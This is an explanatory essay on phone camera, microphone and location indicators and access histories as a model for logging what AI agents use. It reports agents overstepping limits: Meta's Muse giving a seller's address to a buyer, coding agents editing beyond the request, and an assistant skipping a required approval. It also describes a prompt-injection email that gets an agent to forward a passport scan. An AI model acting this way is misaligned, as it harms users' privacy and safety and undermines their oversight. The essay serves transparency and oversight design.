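# Phone-style access indicators and histories as a model for showing what an AI agent has used

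## Granted permissions, used permissions and AI agents

Smartphones show how apps use a few sensitive parts of the device. When an app turns on the camera or microphone, an icon called a live indicator appears on the screen. Afterwards, an access history in the settings lists the use and its time. Both features predate the spread of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Android, Google's operating system for phones, has begun to extend this idea to agents with a history of which apps an AI assistant has used.

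Suppose a woman opens her phone's settings and finds that a voice-recording app used the microphone at 14:02. If she was in a private meeting then, she can delete the app. Later that day she asks an agent to get her money back for a cancelled flight. It spends ten minutes in her mail, files and browser, then reports "done". The refund may well be on its way, but she does not know which messages the agent opened, whether it looked in the folder that holds her passport scan, or what it typed into the airline's website. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of agent interfaces, calls what she is missing process transparency, meaning that an agent reveals its plans, actions, tool use and intermediate states as well as its final result.

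### Three facts about a permission

A permission lets a program use something the system otherwise blocks. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, Google's guide for app makers, divides what permissions protect into restricted data, such as the user's contacts, and restricted actions, such as recording audio. The system grants low-risk permissions automatically when the user installs an app. An app must request riskier ones while it is running, and the system then prompts the user to allow or deny them.

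A granted permission is one that an app or agent may use, whether or not it ever does. An exercised permission is one that the program has used at a particular time, and each use is an access. Neither the grant nor the access determines what the program then did with whatever it obtained.

A list of granted permissions is a poor guide to what an agent did, because permissions often go unused. A messaging app may have microphone permission for voice notes on the phone of someone who only types. Someone may connect mail, calendar and cloud storage to an agent and then ask it only for a packing list. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of their permissions. The analysis covered cloud accounts, not personal assistants, but agents reach their resources through access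 controls built for people and services.

The same access can also lead to different outcomes. An app that records sound for forty seconds at 14:02 may discard it, transcribe it on the phone, or upload it to a server. An agent that opens a tax return while looking for a postal address may not use the return, or it may copy a figure from it into an email to a stranger.

In September 2026, a Toronto reviewer, Matt Robb, let Muse handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Meta had just released Muse, an agent that it advertises as a personal assistant. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse shared Robb's home address with a buyer and arranged a pickup without his knowledge. According to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, Robb had entered the address as the pickup location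 but says he never allowed Muse to share it with buyers. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse replied "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out.

Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it remained unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. An entry recording that Muse had used the Marketplace account that day would have been true and new to Robb, but he would not have learned from it that a family was on its way to his building.

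Even when permissions are clear, an agent can stay within them and still do something its user did not ask for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents and surveyed 115 more. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. Another found that full permission sometimes led to extra files and an edited README, the document that introduces a project. In both cases, the agents stayed within their permissions but did more with them than the interviewees had expected.

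### Prompt, indicator and history

Phones have separate devices for the time before an access, during it and after it, and discussions of "permissions" often run them together.

Before an app uses a permission, the user decides whether to grant it in a pop-up prompt that offers "allow" or "deny". The user makes this choice without knowing how often the app will use the permission, or for what.

A live indicator shows access as it happens. According to Android Developers' *Explain access to more sensitive information*, phones with Android 12 or higher show an icon in the status bar when an app uses the microphone or camera, and the user can open the Quick Settings panel and select the icon to see which app it is. The indicator is useful only if the user looks at the screen while the icon is still showing.

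The access history lets people check later for access they didn't see happen. Android's version is the Privacy Dashboard, a screen in the system settings with separate timelines for location, camera and microphone. Each timeline shows which apps used that type of data and when.

The indicator and the history show that an app is using or has used a permission, but they do not change what the app may do. It is up to the user to withdraw the permission or delete the app. Android also has device-wide switches for the camera and the microphone. Apps receive a blank picture when the camera switch is off and silence when the microphone switch is off. None of these features shows what happened to a recording. The closest Android comes is to let developers add their own explanation of their app's behaviour to its entry in the dashboard. The user can open this explanation from an information icon.

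### How an AI agent works

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine large language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. This division of labour matters for any record of what an agent did. A language model on its own only produces text. A surrounding program, the host, gives it the user's goal and a list of tools, such as "search mail" or "read file". The model then writes a structured request to use one of them, called a tool call. The host carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model writes another call or a final answer.

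In the flight example, the loop might begin with a search of the mail for the booking. The model reads the confirmation it finds, calls a tool to open the attached PDF, takes the booking number from it, and calls the browser to load the airline's refund form. Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. If the confirmation had been missing, the agent might have gone through the bank statements instead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, treats the tool call as the basic unit of analysis because it is the point at which the model's plan is carried out, by reading data, sending a message or making a payment.

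The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common format for connecting agents to tools. A service that offers tools runs an MCP server, and the host application contains a client that communicates with it. The client requests the server's list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of the inputs it needs. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the tool's name and inputs to the server, which returns a result. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client calls a weather tool with the input "New York" and receives a few lines of text with the temperature and conditions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the protocol as the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic introduced the protocol and has an interest in saying so, but MCP is widely used. Model Context Protocol's announcement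 of the July 2026 version (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

Two details of the July version affect record-keeping. The header of each web request now contains the name of the tool, so a gateway between client and server can read it without opening the body. Each request also identifies the client application that sent it, but the protocol has no session that links one request to the next.

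Many tools reach into online accounts, so an agent needs credentials to use them. The user could give it a password, but a password opens the whole account, and the user can revoke one program's access only by changing the password for all of them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the usual alternative, a delegated access token. In its example, a printing service needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. The owner signs in with a server that the site trusts and approves the request, and the server issues the printing service a token with a specific scope and lifetime. The printing service never sees the password. The token carries a granted permission, and each request that presents it is an access. That access happens on the photo site's computers, not on the owner's phone.

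An agent can also hand part of a task to sub-agents, which are model-driven workers with their own instructions and sometimes their own credentials. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said of sub-agents' activities and instructions that "you can't really perceive that". Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asked, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

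An agent can also be subject to prompt injection, in which text placed in material it reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page or an email as text, and has no dependable way to tell instructions from information. Someone who wants the woman's passport scan can email her instructions for any agent that reads them to forward the scan to an outside address. If her agent reads that email while looking for the flight confirmation, it may comply, using the mail and file permissions she granted. Surapani and colleagues give the inbox as their example of a resource that an agent reads from and that can also contain hostile instructions.

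### From prompts to records

The prompt, the indicator and the history all have counterparts in the guidance for agents. Model Context Protocol documentation recommends that applications present confirmation prompts, show clear visual indicators when a tool runs, and log tool usage for audit. The protocol cannot enforce the principles of consent behind these recommendations. Google has built something like a live indicator for the screen automation in its Gemini assistant, which operates other apps on the user's behalf. According to Android Developers, the user can follow a task through notifications or a "live view" and take over at any point.

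Of the three, the prompt suits agents least. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) notes that a phone app needs only a handful of resources while it runs, whereas an agent often needs several pieces of the user's data to answer a single query. It warns that a phone-style prompt for each piece would add to permission fatigue. When Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, they found products at both extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permission policy, with no way to approve in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no way to set permissions for that browser and went into Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot, on a setting labelled "Needs approval", sometimes approved an action itself. It created an email draft this way, and the only sign that it had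 skipped the approval was a tag in the browser's developer console.

If users answer fewer prompts, or answer them less carefully, they rely more on the indicator and the history to see what an agent has used. There is demand for both. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% wanted persistent information or audit logs and 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a picture of the file system that showed "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw".

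### The transfer argument

Researchers already use the phone as a model for agent permissions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes that an agent's skills declare the permissions they need, as mobile apps do, and that the software running the agent enforce those permissions at every tool call. A weather skill, for example, could not read private email. The proposal concerns what an agent may do, but a parallel argument applies to showing what it has done.

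1. Every access passes a mediation point, a place where software can check it and log it. On a phone, the operating system stands between the app and the microphone. For an agent, the natural candidate is the software that carries out its tool calls.
2. Each access has one identifiable actor. The phone's timeline can put an app's name beside each entry, and an agent's history would need a name that is just as definite.
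3. The categories of access are few, and people understand them. Android's dashboard has three, and nobody needs to have "microphone" explained. An agent's might be mail, files, calendar and browser.
4. People notice the indicator or consult the history, and can do something about what they find, such as stopping the agent or withdrawing a permission.

Therefore a phone-style panel, with a live indicator and an access history, would tell users what an agent has used.

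The premises about mediation and actors affect whether the record is correct, because an access that bypasses the mediation point leaves no entry, and one that several actors could have made may appear under the wrong name. The premises about categories and attention affect whether a correct record is useful to its reader. The conclusion covers only exercised permissions. If it holds, the woman with the cancelled flight can see a list of the mail, files and sites that her agent used, with times, but not necessarily what the agent did with them.

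## How a phone decides to show the camera, microphone or location indicator

The operating system draws the indicator, because an app that drew its own could leave it off and listen in secret. On Android, the system makes a record as it hands over the data, and the icon comes from that record. The first two premises of the transfer argument depend on the record, because every access is supposed to pass through the point where the system makes it, and each entry includes an app's name.

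### From the request to the dot

Take the voice-recording app that used the microphone at 14:02. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators*, part of the documentation that accompanies Android's source code, the access goes through these steps:

1. The app asks the system for sound from the microphone.
2. The system checks whether the app has microphone permission. If so, it notifies the data provider, here the audio service, and notes the use as an app op, Android's internal record that an app has used a protected function.
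3. The provider sends the sound to the app.
4. The System UI, the part of Android that draws the status bar, receives the new app op. It runs a few checks and draws an icon, which soon shrinks to a dot.
5. If the user opens Quick Settings and taps the icon, the System UI fetches the list of recent uses and opens a dialog with the app's name.

An app op can record a moment or a stretch of time. For a single use, such as one location reading, the software calls noteOp, which records an access with no duration. For a recording, it calls startOp at the beginning and stopOp (finishOp in the source code) at the end, and the record marks the access as running in between.

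According to comments in the source code of the Android Open Source Project, the provider, which is the service that hands out the data, makes these calls, though the documentation describes apps as making them. A call to noteOp returns whether the app may have the data and also logs the use, so a service that checks an app in the normal way creates a record. Another function, unsafeCheckOp, returns the answer without logging anything. According to the comments, programmers who use it should also call noteOp or startOp when they hand over data.

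So the mediation point is partly a convention that each service has to follow. For example, call audio takes a separate route through the phone, and the calling software must report its own use of the microphone. Manufacturers also modify Android, so the Android Open Source Project sets compatibility requirements for them. Under the Android 17 requirements, they must use app ops to record "each and every programmatic access" by apps to data protected by the riskier permissions.

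An app can also pass data on after the system has released it. If a mapping app gets the location and forwards it to a second app, only the first transfer goes through the system's location service. The forwarding app is supposed to report the second transfer by calling Android's noteProxyOp function. Android then records whether the report came from a trusted or an untrusted app. This distinction is useful because a dishonest app could report its own access under another app's name.

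App ops cover far more than the indicators do. Android logs an app op when an app reads the contact list, for example, but shows no dot. Only the camera, microphone and location have dots, although Android signals a few other things in different ways. *What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, 2021) announced a brief message at the bottom of the screen whenever an app reads text that the user copied from a different app. Android also keeps a notification up while software records or casts the screen. An agent spends most of its time in mail, files and web pages, which in this scheme are closer to the contact list than to the microphone.

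### The timing rules on a clock

An app can read the location in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to see an icon that lasts only as long as the access. Android therefore keeps the icon up for at least 5 seconds when an app uses the microphone or camera and at least 10 seconds when it uses location, even if the access has no duration. If an access lasts longer than the minimum, the icon stays up until the access ends.

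The dialog also includes "recent" accesses, meaning those from the last 15 seconds, or the last 20 for location. Manufacturers may let the icon shrink after one second, but it must stay visible and nothing may cover it.

Suppose the voice recorder runs for forty seconds while its owner uses two other apps.

| Time | What happens | Status bar |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:00 | The recorder starts the microphone | Microphone icon |
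| 14:02:01 | The recorder is still running | The icon may shrink to a dot |
| 14:02:24 | A messaging app uses the camera for one second | Microphone and camera |
| 14:02:27 | A shopping app uses the camera for one second to scan a barcode | Microphone and camera |
| 14:02:32 | The shopping app's five-second minimum runs out | Microphone only |
| 14:02:36 | The owner taps the indicator | The dialog opens |
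| 14:02:40 | The recorder stops | Nothing |

When the dialog opens at 14:02:36, it shows the recorder as active. Both of the other apps used the camera within the last 15 seconds, so both qualify as recent, but the dialog shows only one of them. Android lists every active app but only one app as the source of recent camera or microphone access, even when several qualify. An owner who assumed the dialog was complete would wrongly conclude that the other app had not recently used the camera. If she first looks a minute later, she will see neither app in the dialog and will need the stored timeline in the settings to find them.

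Location differs in that the dialog lists every qualifying app that used it within the window. If a weather app reads the location once at 14:10:00 and stays on the screen, the location dot stays lit until 14:10:10, and the app counts as recent until 14:10:20.

### When no dot appears

Before drawing an icon, the System UI checks whether the user has muted the microphone or switched off the camera. If so, no icon appears when an app tries to use that sensor. Instead, Android shows a message that the sensor is blocked, and the user has to choose whether to keep it off. Leaving out the icon seems right, since the app receives only silence or a blank picture.

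The exceptions for system apps are harder to justify. The System UI treats these apps differently from apps that the user has installed, and some system software may use the microphone without showing an icon. One example is software that listens for a wake word, the spoken phrase that starts a voice assistant. It has to listen all the time, so an indicator for it would always be on and would be useless. The Android Open Source Project exempts this listening and certain preinstalled services that interpret sound, images or text.

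To qualify for the exemption, the wake-word detector cannot be an app that the user installs. It may receive at most 30 seconds of sound each time the hardware triggers it, and when it finds no wake word it may pass on no more than five bits of data, far too little to hold any speech. When it does find one and alerts the assistant, the microphone indicator must come on. Manufacturers must also show the camera and microphone indicators for any system app that has a visible interface or deals directly with the user.

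These limits are reasonable, but the phone's owner cannot see whether the phone keeps to them. Manufacturers must log the size of every transmission from the detector so that security researchers can inspect it. Because of the exemption, everyone else sees no indicator and has to trust the manufacturer.

The location indicator has the newest rules and, for ordinary apps, the largest gap. Android had long shown an icon when an app checked the location, but users could not tap it to see which app it was. Android Authority's *Android 16 QPR3 finally lets you see exactly which app is tracking* (2025) reported that a test version of Android had added a blue icon that opens a list of those apps. Google had tried this in Android 13 but never released it. The feature is now part of Android 17, and Android Developers' *Redefining location privacy* says users will see an indicator "whenever a non-system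 app accesses their location".

An app must also be in the foreground for its location use to light the indicator. Montgomery added this filter to the System UI in *Update the location privacy item to only show for non-system, foreground location*. The app does not have to be on the screen. It can instead be running a foreground service, which is work that an app carries on under a standing notification, so an app tracking a run from someone's pocket still lights the indicator. An app that checks the location from the background without such a service does not. The dialog also leaves that app out, according to the copy of Android's code that the e Foundation publishes. In both the indicator and the dialog, the background filter applies only to location.

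Leaving out background location access is an odd choice, because people are least likely to notice an app that tracks them while they are doing something else. Android Authority welcomed the new icon because background access can be invasive, but the icon doesn't cover that access. Android instead requires the phone to schedule a notification reminding the user after an app has used its background location permission. That may be the better design for something that happens many times a day, but unlike a live indicator, the user sees it only after the access. Even when the location dot does appear, it is easier to miss than the others, because Montgomery's change also removed the opening animation when location is the only access shown.

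### Apple's dots

iPhones have had similar indicators since iOS 14. An orange dot means that an app is using the microphone, according to Apple's *About the orange and green indicators in your iPhone status bar*, and a green dot means that an app is using the camera, with or without the microphone. People who have trouble telling the colours apart can turn on a setting that makes the orange dot a square. For location, Apple's *Control what you share on iPhone* describes an icon that appears in the status bar while an app is using Location Services.

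Green means the camera is on, with or without the microphone, so someone who sees it cannot tell whether the app is also picking up sound. Android also lets manufacturers merge the two indicators, but if the microphone comes on while the camera indicator is showing, the text, icon or colour has to make that clear.

The iPhone dot, like Android's, does not show the app's name. The user can find the name in Control Center, the panel of quick settings. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* says a message appears at the top of the panel after an app has recently used the camera or microphone. According to 9to5Mac, a news site about Apple products, "recently" means within the last few minutes. That is much longer than Android's 15 seconds, so someone who only glimpsed the orange dot has a fair chance of finding out which app triggered it.

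### A dot on the screen and a light on a wire

Most MacBooks have a small green lamp beside the camera instead of a dot. Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026) sets out the case for this design. A manufacturer can wire the lamp to the camera hardware so that no software, whatever its privileges, can run the camera without lighting the lamp. A dot is a patch of coloured pixels, so malicious software with enough control over the system might draw over it.

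A camera lamp's reliability depends on how it is wired, though. According to TidBITS's *What's New in Apple's Platform Security Guide*, before 2008 people could reprogram the cameras in Macs to run with the lamp off. This came to light through a scandal over a school that spied on pupils through their laptops and an attempt to blackmail a Miss Teen USA.

Apple has since tried to make the dot as hard to bypass as a well-wired lamp. The MacBook Neo shows a dot on the display instead of lighting a lamp. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* describes a design meant to stop untrusted software from turning on the camera without the dot, even if that software controls the kernel, the core of the operating system. The developer Guilherme Rambo told Daring Fireball that the code that draws the dot runs in an "exclave", a separate small operating system on the same chip, which exchanges very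 little with the main one and sends the dot straight to the display hardware. 9to5Mac reported that Apple introduced the technique with the M4 iPad Pro and brought it to phones with the iPhone 16.

Rambo rates this as "almost as secure" as a lamp, and John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball, withdrew an earlier assumption that lamps were much safer. The "almost" seems fair because the exclave is still software, and a flaw in it could break the link between camera and dot, whereas the lamp needs only a working circuit. Unlike the lamp, the dot also indicates microphone use. A lamp can't show which app turned the camera on, so a MacBook, like a phone, needs the operating system's records for that.

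A lamp can be wired to a camera's power supply, but no single circuit carries current only when an app gets the phone's location, because the phone can work that out from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth devices or cell towers. The location dot therefore has to rely on the software's record of what it shared. An indicator for an AI agent would have to do the same, because no circuit carries current only when the agent opens a mailbox or a folder. The closest equivalent to an exclave would be a logger that runs separately from the agent and that the agent cannot alter.

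### What a lit dot establishes

When a dot is lit and the user has looked up the app's name, they can conclude only that the app is using that sensor now or was using it a few moments ago. They can't tell what the app does with the sound or picture.

The indicator also doesn't show the reason for the access. A microphone that comes on at the wrong moment may be caused by spying or by a programming mistake, and 9to5Mac suggests asking the developer. Android goes slightly further by letting developers label the part of an app that made the access and showing that label in the dialog. But because the developer writes the label, users can't rely on it if the app is misbehaving.

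The dot and the app's name are still worth showing. Knowing that an app has used the microphone is often enough for a user to act on, because apps have few good reasons to use it unasked.

People can infer much less when no dot is showing. On an Android 17 phone, the wake-word detector may still be listening, and a background app may still be reading the location.

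## How a phone records and displays past access

Android builds its access history from app ops and displays it in the Privacy Dashboard, while the iPhone's counterpart is the App Privacy Report. Google and Apple keep different data for different lengths of time. These choices matter for AI agents too, because an access history can only show the details that the system saved when it recorded the access.

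### Android's Privacy Dashboard

Google introduced the Privacy Dashboard with Android 12 in 2021. Android Authority's *Hands-on with Privacy Dashboard, one of Android 12's best new features* (2021) describes a test version. The main screen showed a pie chart of the permissions that apps had used over the last 24 hours, above a list of permissions. The chart left out system apps unless the user chose to include them. Tapping location, camera or microphone opened a timeline of app names and times. On the reviewer's little-used phone, the location timeline listed the Google app, Google Fi and Google Play Services. Tapping an app in the timeline opened its permission settings, where the reviewer could change its access.

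The other permissions had no timeline. Tapping "contacts" opened a screen for managing that permission, but it did not show which apps had read the contacts or when. Google told Android Authority that data from permissions such as call log and phone changes too infrequently to be as useful to people as data from the camera, location and microphone. That reason is unconvincing because an app can copy an entire call log in one reading, so a single access may matter more than a hundred location checks by a weather app.

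The phone may record more than the dashboard displays. The database behind the timelines at first covered little beyond the camera, microphone and location. *Capture all runtime ops in discrete op database*, a change by the Android programmer mrulhania, extended it to every permission that an app has to request while running, provided that Google has switched the feature on. The change also adds events useful for spotting malicious apps, such as access to notifications. On a phone with this feature, the system would record which apps read the contacts, even though the owner would have no timeline for contacts.

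Google also explained the 24-hour limit by citing studies which found that people do not recall what they were doing more than a day earlier. An entry from last Tuesday is hard to judge if the reader can't remember that day. But some patterns look suspicious even to a reader who doesn't remember what they were doing. For example, an app might turn on the microphone at three every morning, and the reader would need more than one day's history to see the pattern.

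Android's privacy dashboard, which originally showed only the past 24 hours of access, now also has a seven-day view. Android Authority's *Privacy Dashboard's new 7-day view is not going to wait* (2024) reported that this view had reached phones running an update to Android 15. According to PhoneArena's *Google is now rolling out a Privacy dashboard feature*, people switch between the two views in the dashboard's menu, and the timelines still cover only location, camera and microphone. To support the longer view, Chen's *Support toggling 7d/24h priv dash usages* raised the default time that Android keeps these records from 24 hours to seven days.

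Samsung's Android phones use the company's own version, called "Permission usage", instead of Google's. Bayton's *Permission usage*, an entry in a catalogue of system apps, cites Samsung documentation that describes a 24-hour history.

### How many accesses become one line

A phone can check its location every few seconds, and a timeline with a line for each check would be unreadable. Android reduces the detail when it stores the access. The rules appear in the source code that accompanies Rulhania, in *Create interface for discrete ops persistence layer*, and they use an interval *q* of one minute:

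- An access that starts at time *t* gets the stored time *q* × ⌊*t*/*q*⌋, which is the start of that minute.
- An access that lasts for *d* gets the stored duration *q* × ⌈*d*/*q*⌉, which is *d* rounded up to a whole number of minutes. An access with no duration, such as a single location reading, stays without one.
- When software asks for the history, repeated uses of the same protected function by the same part of an app within one minute come back as a single entry.

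The table applies these rules to the voice recorder and the two camera apps that ran alongside it, and adds two further cases.

| What happened | Stored time | Stored duration |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder used the microphone from 14:02:00 to 14:02:40 | 14:02 | 1 minute |
| The messaging app used the camera for one second at 14:02:24 | 14:02 | 1 minute |
| The shopping app used the camera for one second at 14:02:27 | 14:02 | 1 minute |
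| A weather app read the location six times between 14:30:00 and 14:30:50 | 14:30, one entry | None |
| A video app used the camera for 61 seconds from 14:40:10 | 14:40 | 2 minutes |

The history includes both apps that used the camera at 14:02, whereas the live dialog left one out. But the stored times no longer show that the messaging app used the camera first, and its one-second use is stored with the same duration as the forty-second recording. The weather app's six readings also look like one.

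According to the code's comments, the rounding saves resources. On phones sold to the public, Google can make the interval longer but not shorter than a minute, and it can keep the records for at most 30 days.

Coarse timestamps are acceptable for a phone sensor, because someone who wants to know whether an app listened to a meeting does not need the time to the second. An agent, though, can search a mailbox, open a file and send a message within one minute. The order of these actions matters because the message can contain information from the file, such as a passport scan, only if the agent opened the file before sending the message.

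The timeline shows durations for longer accesses. When Android Authority's reviewer recorded a two-minute video message in the chat app Telegram, the app appeared in both the camera and the microphone timelines with the label "2 mins". These entries were on separate screens, so the user had to work out from the app name and time that they came from the same recording.

Android's developers had earlier built a screen, the Permissions Hub, that grouped accesses differently. It showed the number of accesses, and Galenson's *Show usage duration in Permissions Hub* added their duration for permissions where that made sense. Galenson's *Only coalesce entries if they have the same timestamp* changed how the list worked when the user sorted it by time, so that it grouped an app's accesses only if no other event had come between them. This preserved more of the order of events but made the list longer.

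An entry can also be wrong. AICP's *App-ops*, a copy of the Android project's own guide, warns that services have sometimes recorded an app op when no data was accessed. It advises programmers to check that these records are reliable before relying on them.

### Which part of an app made the access

Most apps contain code that their developers did not write. A weather app may include an advertising library, which is ready-made code that fetches and displays ads. The library runs inside the app and shares its permissions, so if it reads the location, Android's timeline shows the weather app's name. The phone's owner can't tell whether the location was read for the forecast or for the ads. Phones therefore had an attribution problem, the problem of identifying who or what caused an access, years before they had AI agents.

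Android 11 gave developers a way to investigate it, called data access auditing. Android Developers' *Audit access to data* explains how an app registers a callback, a piece of code that Android runs whenever it notes that the app has accessed private data. If the advertising library asks for the phone's last known location, the process goes as follows:

1. The library calls Android's location function from inside the weather app.
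2. The location service notes the app op and sends back the location, with a marker that private data went out.
3. Android's code inside the app finds the marker and runs the callback.
4. The callback saves a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running and which of them called which.

The library's functions appear in that list, so the developer can see that the request came from the ads and not the forecast.

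Stack traces work less well when the data arrives long after the request. An app can ask Android to alert it when the phone enters a certain area, which may not happen for days. By then the code that made the request has finished running, and the app may have been updated. A stack trace taken then would not lead back to the request, so the service is supposed to send a message that helps the developer identify it. According to AICP's copy of the guide, Android also treats every camera and microphone access noted by its lower-level code as a delayed case, even when the app asked for the data directly. The guide calls this "not ideal". It makes the stack trace least dependable for the camera and microphone, two of the three sensors that the dashboard covers.

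Developers can also label parts of their app in advance with attribution tags. In Android Developers' example, a photo-sharing app tags its sharing feature "sharePhotos". When that feature requests the location, the request includes the tag, and Android stores it with the access. Since Android 12, developers have had to declare each tag in the app's manifest, the file that describes the app to the system, and give it a human-readable label. If the app uses an undeclared tag, Android leaves the tag blank.

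A tag is much weaker evidence than an app's name. Android assigns each app an identity and uses it for access control, but the tag comes from the app's own code. Apps must declare their tags, so they can't invent new ones while running, but a developer can still give the advertising code a tag labelled "Forecast", or no tag at all.

Very little of this reaches the phone's owner. The callback and its stack traces go to the developer, who may keep them private. Google encouraged developers to use them. When N-Marandi announced the dashboard, she urged developers to check the data use of third-party libraries as well as their own code. The labels can reach the owner, because Wolsheimer's *Merge "Add application-level 'attributionsAreUserVisible' attribute" into sc-dev* added a setting that lets a developer declare that an app's labels are meant for users. Whether people see a useful label therefore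 depends on the developer of the app they are trying to check.

The system's log is far more detailed than the timeline. A sample in AICP's guide shows Google Play Services reading the contacts under two tags and with no tag. The log records whether each access happened in the foreground or background and whether another program passed the data on. It also includes file access attempts that Android refused. A developer can print the log with a command-line tool, but ordinary apps cannot read it, which at least prevents one app from studying what the phone's owner does in the others.

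The dashboard's information icon opens the developer's explanation of an access. According to Android Developers, Android passes details of the access to the app when the user taps the icon, so the app can tailor the explanation to the type of data and the time.

### Apple's App Privacy Report

Apple's history covers more kinds of access than Google's. According to Apple's *About App Privacy Report*, the feature is available from iOS 15.2, and the phone collects data for it only after the owner turns it on in the settings. The report then covers the past seven days. The phone encrypts the data and stores it only on the device. Turning the report off erases the data.

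Keeping the report off by default protects people who never asked for such a record, but it also means the report is often missing when someone first needs it. If an iPhone owner wonders on Wednesday whether an app listened to Tuesday's meeting, turning on the report will not help, because it does not cover activity from before it was turned on.

The report's Data & Sensor Access section shows how many times each app used a type of data and when. It includes contacts and photos, which have no timeline in Android's dashboard. Some entries may puzzle an owner, such as one showing that Apple TV has used the contacts. Apple explains that Apple TV takes the owner's profile photo from the contacts, and that the Photos app uses them to identify people in pictures. Apple says the names and photos stay on the device in these cases, but the entries would look much the same if an app had sent that data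 elsewhere.

The other part lists the internet domains, such as example.com, that each app has contacted, and Android's timelines have no equivalent. A second list shows the domains contacted by websites that the owner visited inside an app, and a third ranks the domains that all the apps together contact most. The report leaves out private browsing in web browsers but includes sites that the owner visits in the private mode of other apps.

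| | Android's Privacy Dashboard | Apple's App Privacy Report |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | On | Off until the owner turns it on |
| Retention | 24 hours at first, now up to 7 days | 7 days, erased when turned off |
| Categories | Location, camera, microphone | Location, camera, microphone, contacts, photos, media library, screen recording |
| Network contacts | None for ordinary apps | Domains contacted by each app and by websites opened in it |
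| Export | None for the app timelines | A text file |
| Link to revoking | From the timeline to the app's permission | Through the phone's privacy settings |

Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (2026) describes a test version of Android that logs what leaves Private Compute Core, a sealed-off area for features such as live captions. The owner can download or delete the logs. A limited log runs for up to three days and a detailed one for up to 12 hours, and each is capped at 100 megabytes. Before the detailed log starts, Android warns that it may contain sensitive personal information. Neither log covers ordinary apps. Mehta's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) reports that the same test version has a section for AI agents.

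### Inside Apple's exported file

An iPhone owner can save the report as a file by tapping the share button. Apple's *Inspecting app activity data*, written for developers who want to check their own apps, describes the format. The file is plain text, and each record is a set of named fields. Records of type "access" cover sensors and data, and records of type "networkActivity" cover domains.

Each use of a sensor or of protected data produces two access records, one for its start and one for its end. They contain these fields:

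- "accessor" identifies the app.
- "category" names the resource, such as "microphone" or "photos".
- "kind" marks the record as the beginning or the end of the access.
- "timeStamp" gives the time, to a thousandth of a second in Apple's example.
- "identifier" is a code that the two records share, so that a reader can pair them.
- "broadcaster" appears only for screen recording and names the app that supplies the picture.

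A network record covers all of an app's contacts with one domain:

- "bundleID" identifies the app, and "domain" and "domainOwner" identify the other end of the connection.
- "firstTimeStamp" and "timeStamp" give the times of the first and the most recent contact.
- "hits" is the number of contacts in the last seven days.
- "domainType" is 1 if the domain may be collecting information about people across apps and sites, and 2 if Apple has not identified it as doing so.
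- "context" names the website that made the connection, if there was one.
- "initiatedType" shows whether the app or the user started the connection.

The last of these fields depends partly on the developer. Apple's system attributes pages opened in a browser window inside the app to the user, and nearly everything else to the app, including data the app loads because the user tapped a button. A developer can change the label for a particular connection, but Apple asks developers to do this only when the user directly controls the connection, for example by typing a web address.

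The sample below shows what the voice recorder might leave in such a file. It is constructed from Apple's description and does not come from a real phone. Line breaks within records were added for readability.

```json
{"type": "access", "category": "microphone",
 "kind": "intervalBegin",
 "timeStamp": "2026-09-14T14:02:00.000-07:00",
 "identifier": "11111111-AAAA-4AAA-8AAA-111111111111",
 "accessor": {"identifier": "com.example.recorder",
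              "identifierType": "bundleID"}}

{"type": "access", "category": "microphone",
 "kind": "intervalEnd",
 "timeStamp": "2026-09-14T14:02:40.000-07:00",
 "identifier": "11111111-AAAA-4AAA-8AAA-111111111111",
 "accessor": {"identifier": "com.example.recorder",
              "identifierType": "bundleID"}}

{"type": "networkActivity",
 "bundleID": "com.example.recorder",
 "domain": "sync.example.net", "domainOwner": "",
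 "domainType": 2, "context": "",
 "initiatedType": "AppInitiated",
 "firstTimeStamp": "2026-09-08T15:20:11Z",
 "timeStamp": "2026-09-14T21:02:43Z", "hits": 31}
```

The first two records belong together because they have the same identifier, and they show that the recorder used the microphone for exactly forty seconds. Android would have rounded that up to a minute in its stored record.

### From the microphone to the network

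The third record comes closer to showing where the data went. If the developer advertises the recorder as never sending anything over the internet, thirty-one contacts with an outside server would contradict that, and the owner could delete the app on that evidence alone. Android's timeline would have shown her only that a voice recorder had used the microphone.

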